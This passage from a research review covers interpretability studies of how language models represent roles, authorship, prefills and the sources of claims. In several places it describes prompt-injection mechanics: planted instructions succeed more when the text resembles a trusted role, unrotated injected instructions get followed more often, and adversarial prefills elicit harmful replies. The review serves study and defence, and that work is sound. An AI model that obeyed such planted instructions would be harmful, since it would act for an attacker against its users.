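Ye and colleagues avoided this by using web text that had nothing to do with chatting. For each model they took 250 passages and wrapped every passage in each of the five tags. The words are the same under every tag, so only the tag's effect on the activations can tell the five versions apart. At each layer, they trained a linear probe that gives every role r a probability:

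P(r | h) = exp(w_r·h + b_r) / Σ_k exp(w_k·h + b_k)

This probe extends the earlier two-way probe to several roles, with a separate list of weights for each. It reads only the tokens of the passage, not the tags. In some models, the reasoning comes first in the assistant's turn, which pushes the reply further from the start. Ye and colleagues added random filler to the other versions so that the probe couldn't identify the role from position.

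They then applied the probes to a short conversation in which a beginner asks gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, how to grow tomatoes. They ran the conversation through the model with the correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside user tags. The table gives the average probability that the middle-layer probe assigned to each text's original role.

| Tags | Reasoning text | Assistant's replies | User's messages |
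|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 96% | 74% |
| None | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| All tagged as user text | 85% | 92% | 82% |

Removing the tags or using false ones hardly changed the scores. When the reasoning text was in user tags, the probe assigned it only a 2% chance of being user text.

A single conversation about tomatoes could be unusual, so Ye and colleagues repeated the test on 200 real conversations with four models. They kept the users' messages and had each model write its own replies. This time the false tags were tool tags, which should mark their contents as outside data. The table shows how the probes scored the users' messages.

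| Model | User score, user tags | User score, tool tags | Tool score, user tags | Tool score, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 3.8% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 5.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 4.1% | 19.5% |

If the scores followed the tags, the second column would be near zero and the last near 100%. The tool tags had even less effect on text in the assistant's style, which kept assistant scores of 85 to 98%. The pattern held across layers, so later processing didn't correct the confusion. Ye and colleagues also studied attacks that exploit it, and found that planted text succeeded more often when the probe gave it a higher score for a more trusted role.

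### Do style and tags share one representation?

Ye and colleagues conclude that "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" map to the same internal feature, and that the model has no internal boundary between roles. They add in a footnote that the two are the same only "up to overlapping linear projections", which leaves room for a quite different conclusion.

A linear probe measures activations along certain directions and ignores the rest. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and a reasoning tag adds (2, 0) to it while a reasoning style adds (3, 4). On web text, only the first number changes with the tag, so a probe trained on that text learns to use only that number.

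| Text | Change in activation | Probe reads | First number minus ¾ of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, reasoning tag | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Reasoning style, user tag | (3, 4) | 3 | 0 |
| Reasoning style, reasoning tag | (5, 4) | 5 | 2 |

In this toy model, the tag and the style have separate representations that happen to overlap along the direction the probe reads. The probe scores the style above the tag, which would also fit a single signal in which style is stronger, but the last column recovers the tag perfectly.

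The real scores show that tags have some effect. Tool tags raised the tool score in all four models, and the probes could tell the tags apart on web text, where style doesn't indicate the role. So the evidence supports the claim that style outweighs tags along the directions these probes found, but not the broader claim that there is no boundary at all. A fairer test would train a probe on conversations in which tags and style disagree, labeled by tag. Von Klinski and colleagues did something similar when they trained a truth probe on answers that break instructions.

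Ye and colleagues also accepted a probe only if it identified the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations. Style and tags agree in those conversations, so passing this check doesn't show which one a probe responds to, and the check could have favoured probes that are sensitive to style.

Their best argument is that position in the text affects the probe's scores, as style does. They scrambled untagged conversations and inserted gpt-oss-20b's usual system prompt, correctly tagged, at the 100th token. The probe gave the prompt a system score of about 5%, although untagged text at the beginning scored close to 100%. System prompts nearly always come first, so the model could easily have learned to treat any opening text as one. If tags, style and position all move activations along the probe's directions, those directions may well represent the model's overall estimate of what kind of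 text it is reading. Each additional cue makes an accidental overlap seem less likely.

Even then, whether the probe is mistaken depends on what we want it to detect. gpt-oss-20b did write the reasoning in the tomato conversation, so putting everything inside user tags resembles a user pasting in the model's own notes. The 85% score for reasoning then matches who wrote the text, though not who submitted it. That could be useful to someone studying attribution, although recognising a genre is different from a model recognising its own writing.

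Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, refitted the role probes on two newer models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. Every prompt had the same system message and template, with a task followed by outside content. That content included planted instructions in 2,000 prompts per model and was harmless in 1,000 controls. The probe scored how much the outside content resembled system text. A random prompt with planted instructions scored higher than a random control 71% of the time in Qwen and 77% in Gemma, where chance is 50%.

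The tags and layout were the same in both groups, so the content must have moved the scores. This is consistent with Ye and colleagues' claim that what a text says or how it sounds can shift its apparent role. The comparison doesn't test whether tags share that representation, because the tags never varied. Gupta and Tembey also measured resemblance to system text, while Ye and colleagues measured resemblance to user text or reasoning. Gupta and Tembey describe their version as exploratory.

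The controls included texts such as an extract from Jordanian labour law, which doesn't address the reader. System prompts are full of commands, so the probe may have responded to commands in general. Testing the probe on harmless text that contains commands, such as a recipe or a novel in which a general gives orders, would show whether it did.

### Marking data from the first layer

If an ordinary model has to work out a text's role from a tag somewhere earlier in the prompt, an alternative is to build the role into every token. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, did this for two roles, instructions and data. A model normally begins by looking up a fixed vector, the *embedding*, for each token, and the word "delete" gets the same one in a user's command as in a novel. ASIDE leaves the embeddings of instructions alone and rotates those of data by 90 degrees. It splits the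 vector into pairs of numbers and changes each pair by the rule

(a, b) → (−b, a)

so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The new vector is perpendicular to the old one and has the same length. Distances between data tokens also stay the same, so the model can reuse much of what it learned about them, and the rotation adds no parameters to train.

A model needs some training to handle rotated text. Zverev and colleagues took six pretrained models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and trained them on about 52,000 ordinary examples. Each example had an instruction, an input and a good answer, and none involved an attack. For comparison, they trained the same models with an ordinary architecture, where special tokens and a written explanation marked which part was data. A third version, called ISE, adds a learned vector to every data embedding instead of rotating it.

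The separation test puts an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second. ASIDE scored 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than the ordinary architecture, mostly with little change in task performance. ISE did not consistently improve scores.

Probe results suggest that the difference arises because later layers preserve the distinction between instructions and data better under ASIDE than under ISE. In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe could tell instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly at the embedding stage under both methods, as expected by construction. In later layers, probe accuracy stayed highest under ASIDE, while under ISE it fell to about the level of the ordinary model.

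The ordinary model's result is also relevant to the dispute about role boundaries. A probe could reliably tell instructions from data using the model's activations after several layers, on prompts chosen so that individual words wouldn't reveal the answer. However, the same was true of the base model, which had no training on the markers, so the probe may have detected the text's function in context rather than its label.

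Zverev and colleagues then tested whether the ASIDE model uses the rotation. They kept the prompt the same but left the inserted instruction's embeddings unrotated, and the model followed the instruction almost twice as often. Changing only the rotation changed the model's behaviour in the predicted direction, an effect that the role probes' scores cannot show.

However, deciding whether to obey a text is different from identifying who is making its claims. A model could ignore every command in an article and still accept all of its claims. ASIDE also depends on software that can label text as data in advance, as an email program can. It would apply the same rotation to a reporter's words and to those of the minister she quotes. Zverev and colleagues suggest further rotations for more than two levels of authority. One could try the same for quotations, but would first have to find where each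 one starts and ends, and indirect speech often has no clear boundaries.

### Which "I" the chat format brings out

Role tags may matter more before there is any text whose style could outweigh them. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) asked eight small chat models questions about themselves, such as "What does it feel like to be you?", with and without the *chat template*, the pattern of role tags that normally surrounds a conversation. Another model judged the answers. With the template, 53% of answers contained a disclaimer like "I'm just an AI" and 1% claimed feelings or experiences. Without it, disclaimers fell to 36% and claims of experience rose to 15%. The changes went the same way in all eight models.

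This is compatible with the results on role probes. Ye and colleagues measured how a model represents existing text, whereas Maczan removed the tags before there was a reply, when they were among the main clues to who would speak next. Without them, "I feel" could come from a character, a poet or anyone else who might answer the question. There is also no assistant turn, so the sentence doesn't count as the model's own assertion under the definition based on the public record.

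Maczan steered three of the models using the difference between their mean activations with and without disclaimers. The table shows the share of answers that contained disclaimers.

| Model | No template | No template, direction added | Template | Template, direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 53% | 52% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 75% | 75% | 65% |

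Adding the disclaimer direction made up for the missing template in all three models. In Qwen, however, subtracting it lowered disclaimers by 10 points, while a random direction of the same size lowered them by 25, so the drop is not good evidence that the direction is special. The increase is better evidence, since adding the direction with the template in place raised disclaimers by 30 points. Even so, the template may work some other way than through a direction that makes a model say it is an AI.

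Other researchers have looked for an internal representation of the assistant as a distinct speaker. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default persona to a direction in activation space and reports that some kinds of conversation make a model drift from that persona. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) split the persona into smaller parts with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions called features.

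In one study, Gemma 3 4B responded to emotional messages as itself, responded as one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), or wrote stories. The researchers recorded features at the tokens between turns and at the words "you" and "I", then kept those that differed between settings and reliably changed the output under steering. At the three layers they studied, the assistant and the role-played characters shared 30, 44 and 24 features, while the assistant and the stories shared only 1, 7 and 4.

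When a model had already answered in character, steering with three early-layer features made it step out of the role and discuss how to play it. This suggests that role-play adds a character to the assistant, while a story mostly replaces the assistant. That would fit Lampinen and colleagues' finding that fiction barely changed their truth probe's output.

Part of the overlap may come from the study's design, because the assistant and the characters answered many of the same messages, while the stories began from different requests. About 60% of the features found only in stories seem to help start a story, so they reveal little about who is speaking in it.

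### The present speaker and the other one

A conversation also gives a model a simpler way to keep people apart, by marking text relative to whoever is speaking now. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found such a scheme for emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, choosing each speaker's emotion at random. For each of 171 emotions, they then computed four directions:

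| | On the human's turns | On the assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| The human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| The assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two present-speaker directions for an emotion were very similar, and so were the two other-speaker directions, but the present-speaker directions were nearly perpendicular to the other-speaker ones. So Claude represents the present speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's, regardless of which speaker is the assistant. The same pattern appeared when the researchers replaced the labels with "Person 1" and "Person 2".

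After a plain greeting, steering Claude along the "present speaker is afraid" direction made it say that it didn't know what to do, while steering it along the "other speaker is afraid" direction made it tell the user "You're safe." The replies weren't always this clear, and some barely made sense.

An other-speaker direction might also encode how the present speaker is about to react. The present-speaker directions closest to the one for "the other speaker is angry" were those for sorry, guilty and docile. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the dialogues, and it may have written more convincing ones when the two speakers' emotions naturally went together, which would build typical reactions into the directions.

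*Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) reports an arrangement related to the one for emotions, but for facts about people, which are closer to claims. The prompts describe eight characters in turn, each with a trait such as patience or bravery. In Qwen3 32B, the activations during one character's description contained both that character's trait and the previous character's, in largely separate sets of directions. The paper calls these sets the current-entity and prior-entity *slots*.

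To find them, they trained several classifiers at once, along with a router that learns which classifier to use for each character at each token. With α_k as the weight the router gives to classifier k, the predicted probabilities for a character's trait are

p = softmax(Σ_k α_k W_k·h)

where W_k holds the classifier's weights and the softmax turns the totals into probabilities. This lets the same trait have one direction while a text describes its owner and another direction afterwards.

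The same two slots appeared when the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. They also appeared when the user described every character, so their presence alone doesn't show that the model tracks who is speaking. A third slot gives better evidence. During the assistant's later turns, it held characters the assistant had described earlier, and during the user's turns, it held characters the user had described. Because the speakers strictly alternated, the model could have produced this pattern by selecting characters an even number of places back, without tracking the speaker. But no such pattern appeared when only the user spoke, so the model seems to have used the change of speaker.

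No slot belonged permanently to the user or the assistant. So, as with the Othello pieces, a probe trained on the user's turns to detect "the user's claim" could easily fail on the assistant's turns, even if the model still stored the claim as "the other speaker's".

Bogdan and Lindsey also found that the model uses the prior-entity slot only for some purposes. The slot helps with questions about neighbouring characters, such as who came after Alice or whether two traits conflict. For direct questions like "Is anyone in the story tall?", the model relies on the current-entity slot at the original description, although the prior-entity slot also contains the answer. If claims work the same way, a trace of what the user said could persist into the assistant's turn, but the model would still have to look back at the user's own words to answer a direct question about it.

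## Words the model wrote and words put in its mouth

Text under the assistant's role tag can also include a prefill, which the model did not write. Many systems let a developer or user supply the start of a reply, or a complete earlier reply, and safety researchers often use this to see what a model does after a bad start.

Prefills are a good test of whether a model can recognize its own words, because prefilled text has the same role tag as text the model generated. The test is hard because, given the same preceding text, a token produces the same activations whether the model generated it or somebody pasted it in, so nothing in the network directly records who chose it. A model can only tell the two apart indirectly, for example by comparing the words with what it would probably have written.

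### Disowning "bread"

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, could tell a word they wrote from one put in their mouths. Each model read a sentence and was asked for the word that came to mind. Lindsey prefilled the answer with a random word, such as "bread" after a sentence unrelated to food, then asked whether the model had meant to say it or if it was an accident. The models typically called it an accident.

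Lindsey then tried to make "bread" look intended by adding a vector for the concept to the activations over the sentence, before the prefilled word. The vector is the activation just before a model answers "Tell me about bread", minus the average activation for 100 other words. Claude Opus 4.1 now answered that it had meant to say "bread", and it made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

The full experiment used 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word, and counted how often the model called the word an accident. Three controls narrow down the explanation:

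- **Another word's vector.** Lindsey inserted the vector for an unrelated word at the same place, to check that the effect wasn't due to just any disturbance.
- **Later insertion.** Adding the "bread" vector after the prefill, over the question about intent, didn't produce a similar drop in disowned words.
- **Repeating the sentence.** Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence, in case the vector had overwritten it.

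The effect was strongest just past the middle of the network. It was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1, though many of the other models showed it to some degree. (The rate of about 20% in the same paper belongs to a separate test, in which these two models had to notice an inserted concept and name it.)

Lindsey concludes that the model checks its answer against an earlier intention, but the controls are also consistent with a weaker reading. The vector comes from a moment when the model is about to talk about bread, so it could encode a plan to say the word or just the topic. If the vector made the sentence seem related to bread, the model could accept "bread" because it was a sensible answer. The model still copies the sentence correctly, but that doesn't rule out this reading, since copying may rely on earlier layers.

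### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

The separate test, on naming an inserted concept, has drawn most of the criticism. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated it with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen reported an insertion in 53.9% of coherent answers but named the right concept in only 13.9%. For Llama the figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an insertion in the trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

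The wrong guesses had little to do with what was inserted. Three quarters of Qwen's were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. When the researchers ended the insertion before Qwen began to answer, Qwen noticed it about as often but mentioned the right concept much less often. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and that the right answers come from the vector pushing the model to talk about the inserted concept.

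Even the detection is partly in doubt. With a concept inserted, Qwen also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. *Introspection or entropy*, a set of experiments on 14 open models, found that insertions push confident yes-or-no answers toward uncertainty, even on questions like whether the Earth is flat. However, *Latent Introspection* reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model could identify which concept had been inserted earlier. The paper notes that the insertion was switched off before the model answered, so the vector couldn't have been pushing the concept's name into the answer.

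These objections apply less to the "bread" experiment. If the model only detected that something was unusual, any word's vector should have made it accept the prefill, but only the matching word's vector did. The model also wouldn't have to name the concept to detect a match. It could compare two activations, much as the lookback mechanism matches two copies of a mark without identifying what the mark stands for.

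### More certain after its own words

A model's certainty about its next token gives another clue to whether it treats text as its own. The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*,

H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens and p is the probability of each. The unit is the nat. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If each has a probability of 50%, the entropy is 0.69 nats. With probabilities of 99% and 1% it is 0.06, and with 99.7% and 0.3% it is 0.02.

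Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured entropy while Llama 3.1 70B read different texts. The median was 0.02 nats on the model's own chat replies and 1.74 on web pages, which is about as uncertain as a choice between five or six equally likely tokens. Much of this difference could be because the web pages were more varied than chatbot replies and had no role tags.

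A better comparison uses five chat models from different companies, with 27 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered the same 20 prompts, then read all five sets of answers in the assistant's turn. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If Llama simply wrote predictable prose, all five would have had their lowest entropy on Llama's answers.

Asvin G. and Lindsey found almost no difference between entropy on a model's own text and on other text in models with about 2 billion parameters. The gap grew with size, reaching 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. Their summary that entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text, across model families and sizes, therefore can't hold at every size.

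It also depends on training. The base version of Llama, which has had no chat training, showed no special response to Llama's answers. But the chat version had written those answers, so the base model wasn't reading its own text. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 gives a fairer test, because its developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training, and each checkpoint could be tested on its own text. The table compares entropy on a checkpoint's own text and on text from other models.

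| Training so far | In the assistant's turn | In the user's turn, or without tags |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | About the same | About the same |
| Plus example answers | Lower on own text | Higher on own text |
| Plus preferences between answers | Lower on own text | Lower on own text |
| Plus rewards for answers a program can check | Lower still | Lower still, with the larger change |

So the effect depends on the assistant's tag at first but later doesn't. This suggests that the importance of a tag can change during training, which is relevant to the dispute about role probes because those probes responded more to style than to tags. It's also surprising that the effect appears at the second stage. Training on example answers or preferences doesn't require a model to practise on its own output, so the model apparently started treating its own text differently without that practice.

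The effect depends partly on the character the model is playing. Llama wrote answers in eight roles, including a pirate and a scientist, then read them in each role. Entropy was lower when the writing and reading roles matched, and lowest when both were the default assistant. The same network wrote every answer, so entropy must reflect something besides which network produced the text.

### Surprise and the separate route to a report

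Entropy describes the model's output, and Asvin G. and Lindsey also looked for its causes inside the network. One candidate is surprise, S = −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the token it just read. A token with 1% probability has a surprise of 4.6 nats. When a model samples from its own predictions, surprise equals the entropy H on average, so a token is unexpected only to the extent that S exceeds H.

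To measure the effect of surprise, they added different tokens to the same text and recorded how the entropy changed. The results roughly followed a line:

(H' − H)/H ≈ a·(S − H)/H + β

Here H' is the entropy after the added token, a is the sensitivity to unexpected tokens, and β is the change in entropy after a token that is exactly as surprising as expected. The sensitivity was similar in the base and chat models. But β was close to zero on web text and strongly negative in chats, where such a token left the model more certain. The chat measurements covered only the start of a reply, where the first word may determine an unusual amount of what follows.

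They then sorted activations by the surprise of the latest token and averaged each group. Steering Llama toward the high-surprise averages raised its entropy, and steering toward the low-surprise ones lowered it. So the model has an internal measure of surprise that affects how certain it is. A model's own text rarely surprises it, which could explain at least part of the entropy effect.

This measure doesn't explain how models answer when someone asks about a prefill. Llama was told to answer a question and then report whether someone had supplied the beginning of its answer. When the question was "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", Llama usually reported a prefill if the supplied text began "Haggis is". In the five subjects where short prefills reliably triggered such reports, the probability of a report ranged from 56% to 99%.

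Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced the stored information at the user's tokens with information from a prompt that asked for a description of haggis. The probability of reporting a prefill fell below 1% in four subjects and to 16% in the fifth. When the model had answered the open question freely, the same replacement made it report a prefill, because its chosen topic no longer matched the stored information. Both effects occurred even when the researchers made the replacement after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. The verdict didn't change when they applied only the part of the change along the directions for surprise and entropy, but the remaining part had the full effect.

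They interpret the stored information as the model's intention to talk about a certain food. But the swap also changes what the user appears to have asked. "Haggis is" fits a request to describe haggis, so the model could be comparing the answer with the question rather than with an intention. The unaltered trials are better evidence for a comparison with an intention, because haggis is a legitimate answer to "Think of a food" and the model still flagged it. The answer's abrupt opening may also have helped the model detect it.

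### Swapped words and remembered words

A model can react to text it didn't write without reporting it. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) measured both the reaction and the reporting in 19 open models with about 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 100 simple factual questions while software replaced every "the" it wrote with an odd word such as "scarf". The model then continued from the altered text.

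In all 19 models, the next eight tokens were more surprising on average than in an unaltered answer, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats. Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of replies commented on the odd word, but fewer than 0.1% of all replies said that a word had been switched. gpt-oss-20b had the largest rise in surprise, but only 13% of its replies commented on the word. When replies explained the word, the explanation was usually innocent and wrong. Gemma 3 27B wrote that it had been "trying to be playful", and Qwen2.5-14B attributed the word to a typo in the user's question.

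The rise in surprise doesn't show that the models recognised the word as not their own, because an odd word makes the following text harder to predict no matter who wrote it. Putting the same altered sentences in the user's turn would show whether the effect depends on whose turn they appear in. The low rate of correct explanations may also understate what the models could report. The software kept replacing "the" with "lantern" in the explanations themselves, so one reply stated that "lantern" had been replaced with "lantern".

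Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can identify the source of a word, using a task from research on human memory. The model either sees a pair of words and copies the second, or sees only the first and invents a second. It then has to say whether the second word was supplied or its own invention. Both kinds of word appear in the model's own turn, so the model can't use the role tag to tell them apart. In Goffman's terms, the model is the author of an invented word but only the animator of a copied one.

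When asked immediately whether a word was their own or supplied, six Gemma and Llama models correctly identified every word they had invented. Their accuracy on supplied words ranged from 47.9% for one model to 100%. Many of the errors came after a model miscopied the supplied word. If it then labeled the word it had written as its own, the scoring counted this as a mistake, although the label was arguably right.

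When the models first worked through a list of pairs and answered the source questions afterwards, the pattern reversed. Without feedback, they correctly identified the source of 76% of supplied words and 38% of invented ones. This gap could reflect a bias toward answering "from outside" rather than better memory for supplied words, since a model that always gave that answer would score 100% and 0%. A standard measure that removes such bias, d′, is zero for guessing and was about zero for most of the models. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, with a d′ of 2.0 on the shorter lists. Feedback raised this to 2.3, but Llama then tended to be more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. The same feedback made Gemma 3 12B systematically give the wrong source.

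### Authorship or familiar text

These experiments mostly detect whether text fits the model's expectations, which usually but not always indicates whether the model wrote it. A model that samples its words at random will sometimes write one to which it gave a probability of 1%, so text it wrote can still be unexpected. Conversely, a skilled imitator could supply exactly the sentence that the model would have written, and no measurement of the activations could reveal the imitator, because the activations would be identical.

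Text can be familiar to a model without each token being predictable. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), classifiers trained on a model's activations were consistently better at telling its news summaries from human ones than a score based on how predictable the text was. For one Mistral model without access to the prompt, the human summaries were mostly more predictable than its own. The activations must therefore contain other information, such as style. Because the comparison was with human writing, that could be the style of chatbots in general rather than of this model.

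Asvin G. and Lindsey found a more specific difference when they kept the chat format fixed and replaced only the assistant's replies with those of a small Qwen model. Llama's activations encoded surprise and entropy in one set of directions when it read the original replies and in a nearly perpendicular set when it read Qwen's. This may be a signal of authorship, or it may reflect the difference in quality between replies from a 70-billion-parameter model and a 3-billion-parameter one.

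*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) found that when models are asked whether they wrote a text, they tend to say they wrote text that they judge to be better. Their accuracy also varies with the task and with whether the text is in user or assistant tags. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models were close to chance at picking which of them had written a passage. Most of these models rarely answered "yes" when asked whether a text was theirs, so a model could do badly even if it had a usable signal of authorship.

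### Writing a claim and standing behind it

Even perfectly identifying which words a model wrote wouldn't show which claims it is committed to, because a model can report a claim in its own words without endorsing it. It can also rely on a claim that someone else wrote. If someone prefills "The bridge is unsafe" and the model continues "so the city should close it today", the continuation relies on the prefilled claim.

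Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this difference in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They collected trivial questions that a model always answered the same way, such as whether it prefers indie games or blockbusters, and prefilled text arguing for the opposite choice. The prefill could be the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or a complete earlier reply. They recorded whether the model returned to its usual answer and whether, when asked, it said that someone else had written part of its text.

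The two often came apart. For Claude Opus 4.5, the table shows how often only one of them happened.

| What was prefilled | Said the text was foreign but kept its position | Returned to its usual answer but claimed the text |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier reply | 4% | 28% |
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |

Different cues also affected the two measures. When another model reworded the prefilled reasoning, Claude models became much more likely to call it foreign, but not consistently more likely to abandon the position it argued for. When a prefill argued against a model's usual choice, the model became far more likely to return to that choice. This had a weaker effect on whether the model called the text foreign.

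In one example, Opus 4.5 continues a prefilled paragraph in praise of blockbusters and then gives "my own perspective", which favours indie games. It treats the praise as not its own view, but doesn't say that anyone else wrote it. This suggests that the model distinguishes views it holds from views it only states, though a strong preference for indie games could produce the same reply even if the model kept no record of whose view the praise was. It also matters whether the model is asked about the text, because models almost never pointed out a replaced reply when they only had to continue the conversation.

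Judgments of authorship can also be mixed up with judgments of responsibility. Some models in Wang and colleagues' study claimed successful coding sessions as their own more often than failed ones. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) found that ten open models said they had intended about a quarter of the harmful replies that prefills had elicited, and that disowning the rest depended largely on refusal. Someone who says "I didn't mean that" may be denying that they chose the words, or withdrawing a claim they chose to make.

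Separating a signal for authorship from a signal for commitment would take an experiment that varies both. A model could write "I can confirm that the bridge is unsafe" in one conversation and "Maria said that the bridge is unsafe" in another, and a researcher could prefill the same two sentences in other conversations, after questions that make them unlikely replies. An authorship signal should distinguish the generated sentences from the prefilled ones, and a commitment signal should distinguish the confirmations from the reports. Low entropy on a model's own text gives no reason to expect a commitment signal, because the model writes its quotations as well as its assertions.

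## Does a model keep track of where a claim came from?

Suppose a user gives a model a document stating that the capital of France is Paris, then asks for the capital of France. The model answers "Paris", which it could have read in the document or recalled from training. Researchers call an answer *contextual* if it comes from the document and *parametric* if it comes from the model's parameters, the weights that training adjusts. Evidentials in Turkish and Quechua mark this kind of difference in how a speaker knows something. The difference matters for attribution because a model with no record of a claim's source can only repeat the claim as its own. Models are much better at tracking the source of claims from documents they are reading than from documents they were trained on.

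### Reading and remembering

When a document contradicts what a model has memorized, the answer can reveal its source. If the document says the capital of France is Tokyo, the answer "Tokyo" must come from the document and "Paris" from memory. But a probe trained on such conflicts may learn how the model resolves them rather than where its answers come from. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) therefore introduces AttriWiki, a dataset without conflicts.

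The researchers used another model to pick names from short passages drawn from 20,000 Wikipedia pages. They then tested in three ways whether the model under study could supply each name without the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, so the model had to remember it. If it couldn't, they left the name in and deleted a different one, so that a missing name wouldn't reveal whether the answer came from memory or from the passage. Each passage ended with an unfinished sentence that called for the tested name. This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

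The linear probe estimates the probability that the answer comes from memory. It reads a weighted average of the activations from all layers, with weights learned during training. The probe scored 0.91 to 0.92 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, at the first token of the answer, and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name. Classifiers given only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording contained some of the information about the answer's source, but not most of it.

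The probe also worked on other question sets without retraining:

| Does the model know the answer? | Passage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | Contains the answer | 92–99.6% labelled contextual |
| Yes | None | 96–99.6% labelled parametric |
| Yes | Unrelated | 92% labelled parametric |
| Yes | Unrelated, but contains the answer's words | Score of 0.72, where chance is 0.5 |
| Yes | Contains the answer | 87% labelled contextual |

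A crude rule that calls an answer contextual whenever its words appear in the passage would do well on most of these tests. Only the fourth row separates this rule from real tracking of the source, and the probe did much worse there, so it probably relies on the rule to some extent. A more flexible probe with a hidden layer fell to 0.54. The 87% in the last row can't be marked right or wrong because nobody knows which source the model used. On documents that contradict the model's memory, the probe scored 0.77 to 0.81, better than an earlier probe that had been trained on conflicts.

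Brink and colleagues also examined how often a model makes errors when it uses the wrong source. When the passage was irrelevant, answers that the probe traced to the passage were up to about 70% more likely to be wrong than those it traced to memory. When the model needed the passage, relying on memory made errors about 30% more likely. These are relative increases, so a 20% error rate would rise to as much as about 34% in the first case and about 26% in the second. Many answers were wrong even though they came from the right source.

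The source of an answer can also be confused with the familiarity of the material. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared a model's activations with and without a passage in the prompt. From the difference, a classifier could tell older Wikipedia passages, which had probably been in the training data, from newer ones. Given a random passage of each kind, it ranked the older one higher 71 to 95% of the time across nine models. But a model can take an answer from a familiar document in the prompt, or recall one from training while reading a new document. Yu and colleagues therefore warn that the signal doesn't establish which source a particular answer used.

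The classifier could be responding to the age of the subject matter rather than to familiarity. The newer passages date from after February 2018 and the models came out in 2024, so the models may well have seen many of those passages too. The classifier still worked, though, when the topics were more closely matched. AttriWiki has a similar weakness, because the names a model can recall tend to be well known. In the last row of the table, however, the probe mostly labelled answers as contextual even when the model already knew them, which is some reassurance.

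### Asking the model where its answer came from

The probe shows that information about the source is present, but not that the model uses it. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does by changing what a model had stored before asking it about its source. As a model reads, it stores two vectors for each token at every layer in its *key-value cache*. The *key* helps later tokens find that token, and the *value* holds the information they retrieve. A token's entries depend on the text before it, so the same question produces different entries after different documents.

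The experiment used 155 simple facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols, and four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. A one-sentence document stated the fact, contradicted it, stated some other fact or said something irrelevant, such as "Snow melted slowly on the hills." After the model had answered, the researchers edited its cache. Only then did they ask whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. They considered three explanations for the reply:

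| Explanation | Edit | Predicted effect on the reply | Replies that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model rereads the document | Remove or replace the document | Changes | 0% |
| The model compares its answer with what it knows | Copy in the same question and answer from a run with another document | None | 100% |
| The model reads a trace left while answering | Copy in the same question and answer from a run with another document | Changes | 100% |

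When the researchers replaced the document, the model could quote the new one, but its reply about the source still fitted the old one. Copying the cached question and answer did change that reply. A model that had answered "Paris" after the sentence about snow now said it got the answer from the document. The question and answer had the same wording in both runs, so the wording can't explain the change. This avoids a problem with Asvin G. and Lindsey's haggis experiment, where replacing the stored information also changed what the user seemed to have asked.

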